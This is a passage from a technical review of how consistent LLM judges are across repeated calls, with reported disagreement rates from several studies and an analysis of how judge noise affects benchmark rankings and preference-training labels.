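Repeated voting and panels both need extra calls. Those calls can still improve accuracy, but a developer doesn't need them for stability if fixed settings already make a judge's verdicts stable. The first dispute is therefore over how much instability remains at temperature zero. For pairs of answers, researchers have reported disagreement rates from 0.13% to 9.7% at that setting, and their results at higher temperatures imply rates above 25%. These rates differ largely because of what the researchers measured and which answers they compared.

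### Fifty calls on closely matched pairs

Yagubyan collected 29 questions in ten categories, such as coding, ethics and mathematics, and for each question paired an answer from GPT-4o-mini with one from GPT-4o. The answers were deliberately close in quality, averaging 9.3 and 9.4 when the judges scored them separately from 1 to 10. The judges, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair 50 times at the default temperature of 1.0. The standard prompt asked for a single label, so they gave no rationale.

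The minority share averaged 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, or 13.6% overall. A few very unstable pairs raised these averages well above the medians, which were 4% and 6%. Each judge had a minority share above 20% on eight pairs. The per-question results list 11 pairs on which GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict and 14 for GPT-4.1-mini, but the paper's summary gives 8 and 10. The averages are rough because there are so few pairs, and their 95% confidence intervals run from about 8% to 20%.

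The per-question results give a closer estimate of the disagreement rate than the overall average does. The rate was at least 18% for GPT-4o-mini and 19% for GPT-4.1-mini, and somewhat higher if the judges split their verdicts three ways on many questions.

Yagubyan then repeated the comparisons ten times at temperature zero. The average minority share fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Using fewer calls accounts for a small part of this drop. GPT-4.1-mini still changed its verdict on seven of the 29 pairs, and its verdicts split evenly on one of them.

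These figures mix sampling noise with position bias, because Yagubyan randomized the order of the answers across the 50 calls. Yagubyan does not say whether the order also varied at temperature zero, but the results suggest that it did. When a judge returns only a label, rounding can reverse its verdict only on a near tie, and a near tie would also have split the calls almost evenly at a temperature of 1.0. At that temperature, the less common verdict made up 40% or more of GPT-4.1-mini's calls on only four pairs, but its verdicts varied on seven pairs at temperature zero. A judge whose preference depends on the order would easily produce this pattern, even if its arithmetic never varied.

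The paper's labels add another uncertainty, because "A" sometimes means the answer shown first and sometimes GPT-4o-mini's answer, and these can differ when the order is random. If A meant the first slot, a judge that always preferred the same answer would return A in about half its calls and look unstable. The results fit the second meaning better. On one reasoning question, both judges returned B in all 50 calls, and on several others both returned A every time. If the letters stood for slots, both judges would have had to pick the second slot every time on that one question and the first slot every time on the others. But if A means GPT-4o-mini's answer, the 21 questions on which GPT-4o-mini favored A may show a preference for its own writing rather than for the first position. Yagubyan acknowledges that self-preference could explain part of the result.

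The experiment is good evidence that verdicts on close pairs vary at a temperature of 1.0, but weak evidence about how much sampling noise remains at a temperature of zero.

### Four judges in a fixed order

Ayyagari ran four judges at temperature zero, all through Google's cloud platform, on fixed answers from ten candidate models. On Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, the judges always saw the reference model's answer before the candidate's and gave an explanation with each verdict. Each judge evaluated every comparison ten times, with 5,000 comparisons on Arena-Hard and 8,050 on AlpacaEval 2.

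In MT-Bench, the judge scores one answer at a time from 1 to 10, and Ayyagari compared two models' scores to see which was ahead or whether they tied. The MT-Bench rate is the share of cases in which that result changed between two runs.

| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench, first turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% |
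| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 14.71% |

The MT-Bench rates are higher for every judge, as expected when scores are often close together. Gemini's scores averaged 9.58 out of 10, so many models tied, and a one-point change in either score is enough to create or break a tie. Verdicts were even less stable on the second turn of each MT-Bench conversation, where Gemini's rate rose from 5.39% to 7.54% and the other judges' rates also rose. Ayyagari showed the judges these turns without the first one, so a request such as "revise your previous answer" made little sense on its own.

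### How often a judge wavers, and how evenly it splits

A disagreement rate of 5% could mean that every comparison is slightly unstable or that a few are very unstable. Ayyagari separates these possibilities by writing the rate as a product:

disagreement rate = share of wavering comparisons × average disagreement rate among them

Over ten calls per comparison on Arena-Hard, Gemini gave the same verdict every time on 87.5% of comparisons and gave differing verdicts on the other 12.5%. Within that 12.5%, two calls on the same comparison disagreed 39.6% of the time, which gives a disagreement rate of 4.94% across all comparisons.

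The share of wavering comparisons varies widely between judges. Dividing each judge's overall disagreement rate by its rate among wavering comparisons gives a share on Arena-Hard of about 0.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On AlpacaEval 2, the share for Sonnet 4.5 was about 24%. The disagreement rate among wavering comparisons varied much less, from 34% to 40% across all judges and both benchmarks.

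We can learn little about the judge from this second number because the method limits the values it can take. Suppose a judge returns one verdict in *a* of ten calls and another in the remaining 10 − *a*. The calls form 45 pairs, and the verdicts differ in *a*(10 − *a*) of them.

| Split of ten calls | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 20% |
| 8 to 2 | 36% |
| 7 to 3 | 47% |
| 6 to 4 | 53% |
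| 5 to 5 | 56% |

A ten-to-zero split doesn't count as wavering, so the average must lie between 20% and 56% if the judge uses only two of the three verdicts. It would be 40.7% if every split from 1–9 to 9–1 were equally common. For R calls, this last figure is (R + 1)/(3(R − 1)), which gives 50% for five calls and 36.8% for twenty. A researcher who used a different number of calls would therefore report a different average for the same judge.

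The observed rates are close to 40.7% because the possible splits were about equally common. Among Gemini's wavering comparisons on Arena-Hard, 26% had a single dissenting verdict, compared with 22% if all splits were equally common, and about half were split 7 to 3 or closer. The rate would have been much lower if most wavering comparisons had only one dissenting verdict. It still tells a developer that a single verdict on a wavering comparison is often not much better than a coin toss. For comparing judges, how often they waver is more useful.

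### How far the rates can be trusted

Ayyagari lists several reasons for caution. All four judges ran on one cloud platform, so the experiment can't separate differences between the models from differences in how the platform served them. It also measured the changes without isolating their causes. Gemini used the smallest reasoning budget the platform allowed, and a normal budget could have made its verdicts more or less stable.

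The platform may also have stored some replies and returned them when it received the same request again, which would make a judge look more stable than it is. It can't have done this for every repeated request, or the rates would be exactly zero, but stored replies may have affected some judges more than others.

Caching could reduce a true disagreement rate of 5% to Haiku's 0.13% only if the platform returned stored replies in about 99% of calls. This estimate assumes that the platform stored one reply per comparison and returned it in a share c of calls. Two calls could then disagree only if at least one of them produced a new reply, so caching would multiply the true disagreement rate by 1 − c². Caching at that level is possible for repeated identical requests.

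Another reason not to treat 0.13% as a fixed property of Haiku is that its disagreement rate was about 2.9%, more than twenty times higher, in the earlier pilot on 80 Arena-Hard prompts. The pilot compared two Gemini models of the same generation, while the full experiment compared each candidate with an early version of GPT-4, so the answers in the pilot were probably closer in quality. The pilot also extracted verdicts from ordinary text, while the full experiment required a structured reply. Ayyagari's results don't show which of these changes lowered the rate, or whether caching did. Gemini's rate fell much less, from between 6% and 8% in the pilot to 4.94%.

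### Agreement corrected for chance

Haldar and Hockenmaier measured how consistently open-weight judges agreed with themselves on MT-Bench at a temperature of 0.6. The judges compared two models' conversations and could declare a tie. Each judge evaluated 761 comparisons three times with the same prompt and settings. The paper reports Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between raters (here, three runs of the same judge) and, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance.

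With D(o) for the average observed disagreement between two verdicts on the same comparison, and D(e) for the average disagreement between two verdicts drawn at random from the whole set,

α = 1 − D(o)/D(e)

As with kappa, an alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The same disagreement rate can give very different alphas, depending on how often the judge picks each answer. Suppose a judge never declares a tie, and two calls on the same comparison disagree 18% of the time. If it picks the first and second answers equally often overall, two verdicts drawn at random from all comparisons disagree 50% of the time, and alpha is 1 − 0.18/0.50 = 0.64. If it picks the first answer 90% of the time, two randomly drawn verdicts also disagree 18% of the time, and alpha is 0.

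For MT-Bench, Haldar and Hockenmaier used a version that gives larger disagreements more weight. If the first and second answers win equally often, a change from one winner to the other counts four times as much as a change from a win to a tie.

| Judge | Alpha on MT-Bench | Alpha on SummaC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.265 | 0.326 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.507 | 0.628 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.563 | 0.788 |

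All six values are below 0.8, the conventional threshold for good agreement. The judges were more consistent on SummaC, where they only had to say whether a summary agreed with an article. A threshold of 0.8 may be demanding for MT-Bench, because people who judged the same conversations agreed with one another at an alpha of only 0.478, so many of the comparisons were probably close or depended on taste.

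Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on 61.3% of comparisons. On the other 38.7%, two of the three pairs of runs disagreed if the verdicts split two to one, and all three pairs disagreed if every verdict was different. Its disagreement rate across all comparisons was therefore between 26% and 39%. This is far above any rate for pairwise verdicts at temperature zero, but the judges were sampling their replies, so it does not show that fixed settings fail.

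### Experiments that found stable judges

Badshah and Sajjad (2024), in *Reference-Guided Verdict*, found that verdicts at temperature zero stayed consistent over five repetitions, although the explanations varied. Three judges, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-3.5, evaluated one model's answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions. Each judge received the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, and replied "True" or "False" with a brief explanation.

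The dataset sample of 100 questions was large enough to detect instability as common as Gemini's. A judge that changes its verdict on 12.5% of items over ten calls should do so on about 10% over five, if its splits are evenly distributed, so Badshah and Sajjad would have seen changes on about ten questions per judge. They could easily have missed instability as rare as Claude Haiku's, and they give no rate. Their task was also easier to judge consistently than a comparison of two good answers. When a judge can check an answer against a reference, there is often a clear reason for the verdict, so different explanations can lead to the same conclusion.

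*Same Input, Different Scores* (Lau, 2026) found that some judges were stable at temperature 0 and others were not. Five judges scored answers from a company's chatbot on relevance, accuracy and completeness, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and repeated this ten times at temperatures of 0 and 1. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the variation almost disappeared at temperature 0. The two GPT-4o models also became more stable, but the two Claude models improved little, and Claude Haiku 4.5's completeness scores varied more at 0 than at 1.

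This is nearly the reverse of Ayyagari's ranking, in which Haiku was by far the most stable judge. The two experiments used different Gemini models, and a score can change slightly without changing which of two answers would win. Still, the contrast is a good reason for developers to test a judge on the intended task, through the intended service, rather than rely on its reputation for stability.

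### Why the reported rates differ

Part of the spread comes from the choice of measure. Yagubyan's 1,450 calls to GPT-4.1-mini at a temperature of 1.0 give a median minority share of 6%, an average minority share of 14%, a disagreement rate of at least 19%, and a 52% share of comparisons in which the verdict varied.

The results are easier to compare as disagreement rates. The ranges below cover the different splits that could have produced the published figures. Yagubyan's rates at temperature zero assume that no question had a three-way split.

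| Experiment and judge | Temperature | Answer order | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haldar and Hockenmaier, Qwen 3 | 0.6 | Fixed | 26% to 39% |
| Yagubyan, GPT-4.1-mini | 1.0 | Random | At least 19% |
| Yagubyan, GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 | Random | At least 18% |
| Yagubyan, GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | Probably random | 10% to 12% |
| Yagubyan, GPT-4o-mini | 0 | Probably random | 3.5% to 5.5% |
| Ayyagari, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | Fixed | 5.2% and 9.7% |
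| Ayyagari, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | Fixed | 4.9% and 5.3% |
| Ayyagari, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | Fixed | 0.1% and 0.2% |

Temperature explains much of the remaining variation, since the three highest rates all come from judges that sampled their replies. At temperature zero, most rates are between 3% and 12%, with Haiku as the exception. Rates also differ between judges on the same platform and comparisons.

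Requiring a rationale may also make verdicts change more often, since a longer reply gives rounding differences more chances to affect the verdict. Yagubyan tested a second prompt that told the judges to think step by step, and it generally made their verdicts less stable, especially on questions that were already borderline. The two prompts also differed in other ways, so the reasoning may not have been the cause.

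It is unclear whether newer judges are more stable. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's experiment, consistency increased from the oldest open-weight judge to the newest. From Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, however, the disagreement rate fell on Arena-Hard but rose on MT-Bench. These experiments include no repeated verdicts from judges newer than Sonnet 4.6, and later models may behave differently.

### A poor judge or a close pair

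When two answers are nearly equal, Brocai and Becker treat a changed verdict as expected noise, not as a sign of a poor judge. On their view, a developer would not need to replace the judge because of such a change.

If a judge's verdicts followed the Bradley–Terry model, two calls on the same pair would disagree about 50% of the time when the difference in strength between the responses was 0.1, 39% when it was 1 and 9% when it was 3. A good judge would then look unstable on a benchmark full of close pairs.

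To test this, Brocai and Becker used two collections of human-rated texts, one of school texts that teachers had compared for ease of reading and one of graded student essays. Six judges compared pairs of texts once in each order. For three of the judges, the table gives the share of pairs on which the judge preferred the same text both times, in the quarter of pairs with the smallest difference in human ratings and the quarter with the largest.

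| Judge | Reading texts, closest pairs | Reading texts, furthest pairs | Essays, closest pairs | Essays, furthest pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 96% | 62% | 84% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 73% | 97% | 77% | 94% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9% | 46% | 19% | 53% |

All six judges were more consistent on the pairs that were furthest apart. Across the twelve combinations of judge and collection, consistency on those pairs had a correlation of 0.90 with how closely the judge's ranking matched the human one. For the closest pairs, the correlation was 0.25, which could easily be due to chance. Inconsistent verdicts on easy comparisons are therefore much more concerning than inconsistent verdicts on close ones.

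These results come from swapping the order of the texts, not from repeating identical calls. Brocai and Becker ran the four open-weight judges locally with deterministic decoding, so an identical call would have returned the same verdict, and every inconsistency came from the swap. The two GPT-5.4 models did not support deterministic output, so some of their inconsistency may be sampling noise. When the logit gap is small, either a swap or a random draw can easily change the verdict, so sampling noise probably also concentrates on close pairs, but the experiment doesn't measure this.

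Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, found a similar pattern on answers written by language models. They gave judges six answers to each of 650 questions. The answers came from six models of very different ability in the easy set, and from a single model in the hard set. Judges were inconsistent about three times as often on the hard set, where even the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, did not keep the same preference on nearly a quarter of pairs. The test also swapped the order of the two answers between calls, so these rates combine position bias with sampling noise.

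Feng and colleagues found evidence that the judge also contributes to inconsistency. When they told judges to write their own grading criteria before comparing the answers, inconsistency fell by 16.1%. The answers were as close in quality as before, so closeness can't explain all of the original inconsistency. The judges had apparently been applying different standards from one comparison to the next.

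Yagubyan's per-question results also suggest that closeness alone does not make a pair unstable, because the two judges mostly gave inconsistent verdicts on different pairs. The correlation between their minority shares was only about 0.1. Each judge had eight pairs with a minority share above 20%, but only two of these pairs were the same, as would be expected by chance. On ethics questions, GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict, while GPT-4.1-mini had an average minority share of 27%. The four questions Yagubyan had classed as hard or ambiguous were among the most stable, with an average minority share of about 5%.

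This does not contradict Brocai and Becker, because all 29 pairs were close in quality. A judge's verdict can change when two answers are close, and the judge's own preferences determine which close pairs this happens on. One judge may rate two good essays as equal while another always prefers the one with headings, which makes the second judge more stable but not necessarily better. A good judge also doesn't have to change its verdict on close pairs. Bradley–Terry probabilities can describe how a group of people divides, but a single careful judge could still pick the slightly better answer every time.

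Ayyagari's experiment can't show independently that verdicts on close pairs are less stable, because it had no human ratings and treated inconsistent verdicts as a sign that a pair was close. Ayyagari notes that an ambiguous prompt could also make a judge's verdicts inconsistent.

### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Researchers could resolve much of this disagreement by testing many judges with one protocol. They would start with texts that people have already ranked, to know which pairs are close and which are far apart. Each judge would evaluate every pair at least ten times in each order, at temperature zero where the model allows it. Analyzing the two orders separately would keep position bias out of the disagreement rate.

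The researchers would also have to prevent services from returning stored replies. If a service doesn't let them turn caching off, they could add a random string to each prompt, as Ayyagari suggests. The string could itself change a verdict, so they would need to measure its effect. They could do this by running an open-weight judge with batch-invariant software, where any change after adding a string must come from the string.

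Running the same model through several providers would show how much of the instability comes from the service. Asking for verdicts with and without a rationale would show how much comes from the rationale.

The experiment would need more than 29 pairs. For a judge that behaves like Gemini 2.5 Pro on Arena-Hard, measuring the disagreement rate to within one percentage point at 95% confidence would take about 800 comparisons at each level of difficulty, with ten calls per comparison. If the rate were close to zero on pairs where one answer is clearly better, fixed settings would be enough for those pairs, and a developer could reserve repeated calls for the close ones. If judges still changed several percent of their verdicts on the easy pairs, a developer could not rely on a single call even for those.

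## Whether unstable verdicts change rankings and training labels

Leaderboards average hundreds of verdicts, so a judge can change some of them between runs without moving a model's score much. Suppose a judge always gives the same verdict on 470 of 500 comparisons and is equally likely to pick either answer on the other 30. The candidate wins about 15 of those 30 in each run, give or take three, so its win rate varies by about half a percentage point. A developer who only needs the win rate can call the judge once per comparison. A developer who turns each verdict into a training label depends on the individual verdicts, although a similar argument applies there too.

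### The variance of a win rate

Suppose there are no ties, and let p(i) be the probability that the candidate wins comparison i on a single call. The win rate over N comparisons with R votes each varies for two reasons. First, a different set of prompts would have different values of p(i). Let B be the variance of p(i) between comparisons. Second, the judge's calls vary even when the prompts stay the same. A verdict that counts as 1 or 0 has variance p(i)(1 − p(i)), and W is the average of this over all comparisons. Averaging R independent votes divides W by R, and averaging N comparisons divides the total by N:

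Variance of the win rate = (B + W/R) / N

More votes reduce only the second term, while more comparisons reduce both.

The disagreement rate is the average of 2p(i)(1 − p(i)), so W is half of it. If the win rate is w, a single verdict on a random comparison has variance w(1 − w), which equals B + W. With a win rate of 50% and a disagreement rate of 5%, the total variance is 0.25, W is 0.025, and B is 0.225.

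| Comparisons | Votes on each | Standard error of the win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 2.24 points |
| 500 | 5 | 2.14 points |
| 500 | Unlimited | 2.12 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.58 points |

Even unlimited votes per comparison reduce the standard error by only 5%, while doubling the number of comparisons reduces it by 29%. With one vote, the standard error depends only on w and N, not on the disagreement rate, so a leaderboard that calculates its error bars from one verdict per prompt already includes the judge's noise.

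Developers who do collect several votes per comparison can easily make their error bars too small. Treating five votes on each of 500 comparisons as 2,500 independent results gives a standard error of 1.00 point, less than half the correct figure. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the effect of this mistake using 16 models that each attempted 99 programming problems five times. The resulting intervals were typically about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems.

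Zhou and colleagues use the same variance formula to calculate how much repeated runs can narrow the confidence interval. On their benchmark, unlimited runs would narrow it by 14% for the median model and by 23% for the model that benefited most. A test suite graded the models' programs, so the variation came from the programs and not from a judge. For a judge and a win rate of 50%, the largest possible reduction in the interval's width is 1 − √(1 − 2D), where D is the disagreement rate. This is 5% for D = 0.05 and 23% for D = 0.2.

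*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) works through an example in which the probabilities p(i) are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and unlimited resampling removes two thirds of the variance. A judge with such probabilities would have a disagreement rate of 33%. Haldar and Hockenmaier's results for Qwen 3, which sampled its replies, are compatible with a rate that high. The case for single votes is therefore much stronger for a judge at temperature zero than for one that samples.

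B drops out when someone reruns the same leaderboard, because the prompts do not change. In the example with a 5% disagreement rate, each candidate's win rate has a standard error of 0.71 points, and the gap between two candidates has a standard error of 1.0 point. A candidate with an average lead of 3 points would fall behind in about one run in 700, while one with an average lead of half a point would fall behind in 31% of runs.

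Instability can also shift win rates in a way that more prompts do not correct. Suppose each verdict differs from the judge's usual verdict with probability e. A candidate that usually wins a share w of comparisons then has an expected win rate of e + (1 − 2e)w, which is closer to 50% than w is. This preserves the ranking if e is the same for every candidate. But a candidate that usually wins 70% of comparisons averages 64% if e is 0.15, while one that usually wins 68% averages 66.2% if e is 0.05. The second candidate then ranks higher on average, and adding prompts does not change that. This ranking isn't necessarily wrong, since the first candidate's wins were less consistent.

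### Rankings from ten identical runs

Ayyagari compared four judges' rankings of ten candidates over ten runs at temperature zero. No candidate switched between beating the reference model and losing to it under any judge. Each judge also ranked the same model first in every run, and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept the same top three and top five.

Repeating a run is unlikely to change whether a candidate beats the reference model if its win rate is far from 50%. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B won about 39.6% and 39.3% of comparisons against the reference. At Gemini's disagreement rate, repeating the run moves a win rate by about 0.6 points, so neither model had a realistic chance of reaching 50%. The order of the two models was much less stable. Gemini reversed it in four of the ten runs, close to the 36% that the variance formula predicts for a gap of 0.3 points.

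With the two Claude Sonnet judges, the membership of the leading group changed between runs more often on Arena-Hard. The table gives the share of pairs of runs in which it changed. The ranges depend on how one breaks exact ties at the group's boundary.

| Judge | Top three | Top five |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 36% to 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51% to 62% | 38% |
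| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 53% |

These percentages make the rankings look less stable than they were. If two candidates are nearly tied for fifth place, and one takes it in six of ten runs and the other in four, the top five changes in 53% of pairs of runs, even if the rest of the ranking stays the same. Haiku's result shows that this takes little noise. At its disagreement rate of 0.13%, a candidate's total over 500 prompts varies by only about half a win, but two candidates were exactly tied for fifth place in three of its ten runs, so a single changed verdict could decide between them.

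On average, two runs of Gemini ordered about one of the 45 candidate pairs in the full ranking differently, and two runs of Sonnet 4.5 ordered about two differently. The largest disagreement between two runs of the same judge was about seven pairs.

### Separating the choice of prompts from the judge's noise

Ayyagari then used a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, to test whether each candidate was reliably ahead of the one directly below it. Each of 20,000 draws took a random set of prompts from the benchmark, some more than once and others not at all, and used one of the ten verdicts for each prompt and candidate. Ayyagari counted two candidates as indistinguishable if the higher one stayed ahead in fewer than 95% of draws.

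To separate the two sources of uncertainty, Ayyagari repeated the procedure, varying one source at a time. One version drew new prompts but used the average of the ten verdicts, which removes nearly all of the judge's noise. The other kept the prompts fixed and drew one verdict for each prompt. The table shows how many of the nine adjacent pairs among the ten candidates were indistinguishable.

| Benchmark and judge | Only prompts vary | Only verdicts vary | Both vary |
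|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Arena-Hard, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Arena-Hard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Arena-Hard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The judge's noise was enough by itself to leave up to four pairs of neighboring models unresolved, but it added at most one pair to those already unresolved because of the choice of prompts. Ayyagari concludes that a deterministic judge would leave nearly as many pairs unresolved, and that Arena-Hard gaps below about 3 points are too small to support a claim that one model is better.

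However, counting pairs understates the judge's contribution, because a pair that is already below the 95% threshold can become less certain without changing the count. The judge's noise also matters more for the gap between two candidates than for one candidate's win rate. Both candidates answer the same prompts, so much of the variation between prompts cancels when we subtract one win rate from the other, but the noise in their separate verdicts does not. In the earlier example, if the two candidates' win probabilities have a correlation of 0.5, the judge's noise makes up 18% of the variance of the gap, compared with 10% for a single win rate, though the choice of prompts is still the larger source.

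Switching judges changed the ranking much more than repeating a run did. On Arena-Hard, Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 ranked about eight of the 45 pairs of candidates in opposite orders, and Gemini and Sonnet 4.6 did so for about 13. Part of this disagreement may come from a length limit that cut off about 13% of the candidates' Arena-Hard answers, since judges may differ in how they treat incomplete answers.

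Ayyagari also checked 15 expected orderings, most of them based on a company selling one model as better than another. Twelve held in all ten of Gemini's runs, but only eight held in every run of every judge. Only two of the other seven failed because a judge changed its own ranking between runs. Three failed because judges disagreed about the winner, and two because all the judges preferred the other model.

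### Variation in the answers

Ayyagari judged the same saved answers every time, but a model given the same prompts again will write different answers. Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, measured variation in both the answers and the judging. They asked three AI systems 120 questions about office documents and collected three sets of answers from each. A panel of three judges then graded every set three times by checking the answers against 5,414 expert-written statements.

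| System | Accuracy | Standard deviation from regrading | Standard deviation from new answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 59.35% | 0.15 points | 0.45 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.83% | 0.15 points | 0.25 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.75% | 0.18 points | 0.37 points |

Generating new answers moved the score 1.6 to 3.1 times as much as regrading did. Variance is the square of standard deviation, so the answers contributed roughly three to ten times as much variance as the judges. The variance from the answers would be a third term in the formula for a win rate, and extra votes on the same answers cannot reduce it.

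The exact ratios are uncertain because Shaik and colleagues had only three sets of answers per system. If scores are normally distributed, a standard deviation calculated from three of them is less than half the true value about 22% of the time. The judges had an easier task than choosing between two good answers, since each only had to decide whether an answer contained a given statement. If the panel's errors were independent across statements, its regrading noise would correspond to a disagreement rate of 2.4% to 3.5%. For a less stable judge, regrading could account for a larger share of the variation.

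### From a verdict to a training pair

With a disagreement rate of 5%, two single-vote labelings of the same 10,000 training pairs would differ on about 500. For each of those pairs, one of the two sets has the chosen and rejected answers reversed, even if the average error rate is low.

Changed verdicts can also determine which pairs enter the training set. *FinTrace* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare a model's attempts at financial tasks with reference solutions, and kept only the pairs in which the reference won. The reference was always the chosen answer, so a changed verdict could add or remove a pair but could not reverse its label.

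To see how reversed labels affect training, suppose that each label departs from the judge's majority verdict with probability e, whatever the pair. A label that matches the majority pushes the model toward the judge's usual preference by an amount g, and a reversed label pushes it the other way by the same amount. The average push is

(1 − e)g − eg = (1 − 2e)g

The model still moves in the intended direction as long as e is below 0.5, but each pair provides less signal. The random variation between pairs stays about the same, so a developer needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many pairs for an equally reliable result.

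| Share of reversed labels e | Remaining signal | Pairs needed, relative to majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 95% | 1.1 times |
| 5% | 90% | 1.2 times |
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 40% | 6.3 times |

At a disagreement rate of 5%, e is about 2.6%, so little of the signal is lost. Yagubyan's average minority share of 13.6%, measured at a temperature of 1.0, would leave 73% of the signal, and making up for the loss would require about 1.9 times as many pairs.

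### Single votes and soft labels in preference training

In direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains on the pairs without a separate reward model, the push also depends on what the model has already learned. Let P be the probability that the model being trained implicitly assigns to answer A being better than answer B. DPO calculates it as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ))

where Δ measures how far training has shifted the model toward A and away from B, in log-probabilities, and β is a constant. Let y be 1 if the label favors A and 0 if it favors B. A training step then changes Δ in proportion to y − P.

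At the start of training, P is 0.5, so the two possible labels push equally hard in opposite directions. Label noise therefore multiplies the average signal by 1 − 2e. If A is the majority winner, y averages 1 − e, and the average push falls to zero when P reaches 1 − e. Noisy labels thus limit how strongly the model learns to prefer A, but they do not make it prefer B.

Supporters of single votes can therefore make a similar argument for training as for rankings. If the judge picks A with probability p, a single vote's push averages p − P. A soft label, which records p instead of a winner, gives the same push without the randomness. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists averaging repeated judge calls as one way to obtain soft labels. With enough different pairs, single votes should produce about the same model as soft labels. A majority label, however, pushes toward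 P = 1 even if the judge picks A in only 55% of calls.

The argument that labeling errors cancel out is weaker when a model trains on a small set of pairs several times. Each pair keeps the same label on every pass, so a reversed label is never corrected. If a large model memorizes individual labels instead of learning what similar pairs have in common, the errors no longer cancel.

### Why noise on close pairs is different

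Real judges reverse labels more often on some pairs than on others. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a robotics paper, distinguishes two kinds of simulated teacher. A stochastic teacher follows the Bradley–Terry model, so it is noisy mainly on close comparisons. A mistaken teacher reverses a fixed share of labels, whether the comparison is easy or hard, which produces labels that no consistent set of preferences could explain. An LLM judge is probably more like the stochastic teacher, since judges are less consistent on close pairs.

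Reversals on close pairs do less damage because the two answers are almost equally good. Suppose a quarter of the pairs are close, with a quality gap of 0.2, and the rest have a gap of 1. If every label has a 10% chance of being reversed, 80% of the signal remains when we weight each pair by its gap. If instead close pairs have a 40% chance and the others are never reversed, 10% of labels are still reversed overall, but 95% of the weighted signal remains.

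The same difference affects methods that correct for noise. Robust DPO, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, assumes a single noise rate e and replaces the ordinary loss L with

[(1 − e) × L(label as given) − e × L(label reversed)] / (1 − 2e)

This restores the average signal if the assumption is true. At e = 0.1, it is equivalent to changing the labels 1 and 0 to 1.125 and −0.125. On a pair where the judge always picks A, the label is always 1.125, which trains the model more strongly toward A than a correct label would. Methods that estimate a separate rate for each pair avoid this problem. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) does this for human labels, with a rate that depends on the content and on how the two answers relate.

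The effect of noise on close pairs also depends on how developers choose the pairs. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes scoring several answers to each prompt with a judge and pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. This usually produces a clear gap. But if all the answers to a prompt are equally good, noise alone determines which score highest and lowest, so the label is random. *TUR-DPO* (2026) instead pairs the judge's top answer with one to which the starting model gives a similar probability. It keeps ties and uncertain pairs but gives them less weight in training.

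Yagubyan found that two judges' verdicts were each unstable on mostly different pairs, so the instability may not be harmless. If a judge's verdict flips between a good answer and a clearly worse one, the reversed labels do more harm than the close-pair model predicts.

### Training experiments

To test how much label noise training can tolerate, *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) randomly corrupted 25% of the labels for a reward model, and the model's accuracy on RewardBench fell from 84.3% to 80.4%. This fits the prediction that moderate noise weakens the signal without reversing it. But because the corrupted labels were chosen at random, the result does not show how a judge's own instability would affect training.

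A training method can also detect some reversed labels without calling the judge again. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates how likely each label is to be wrong as training proceeds. After the researchers reversed 20% of the labels, its average estimate was 47% for the reversed labels and 20% for the rest. The estimates for the two groups overlapped considerably. Reversed labels on close pairs would probably be harder to detect because the correct label is less obvious.

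*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) provides the closest test of repeated judging. The researchers generated two answers to each instruction and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct score them from 0 to 100 on every item of a checklist. They sampled each score 25 times at a temperature of 1.3 and averaged the results. They kept the 40% of pairs with the largest difference on at least one item and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them with DPO.

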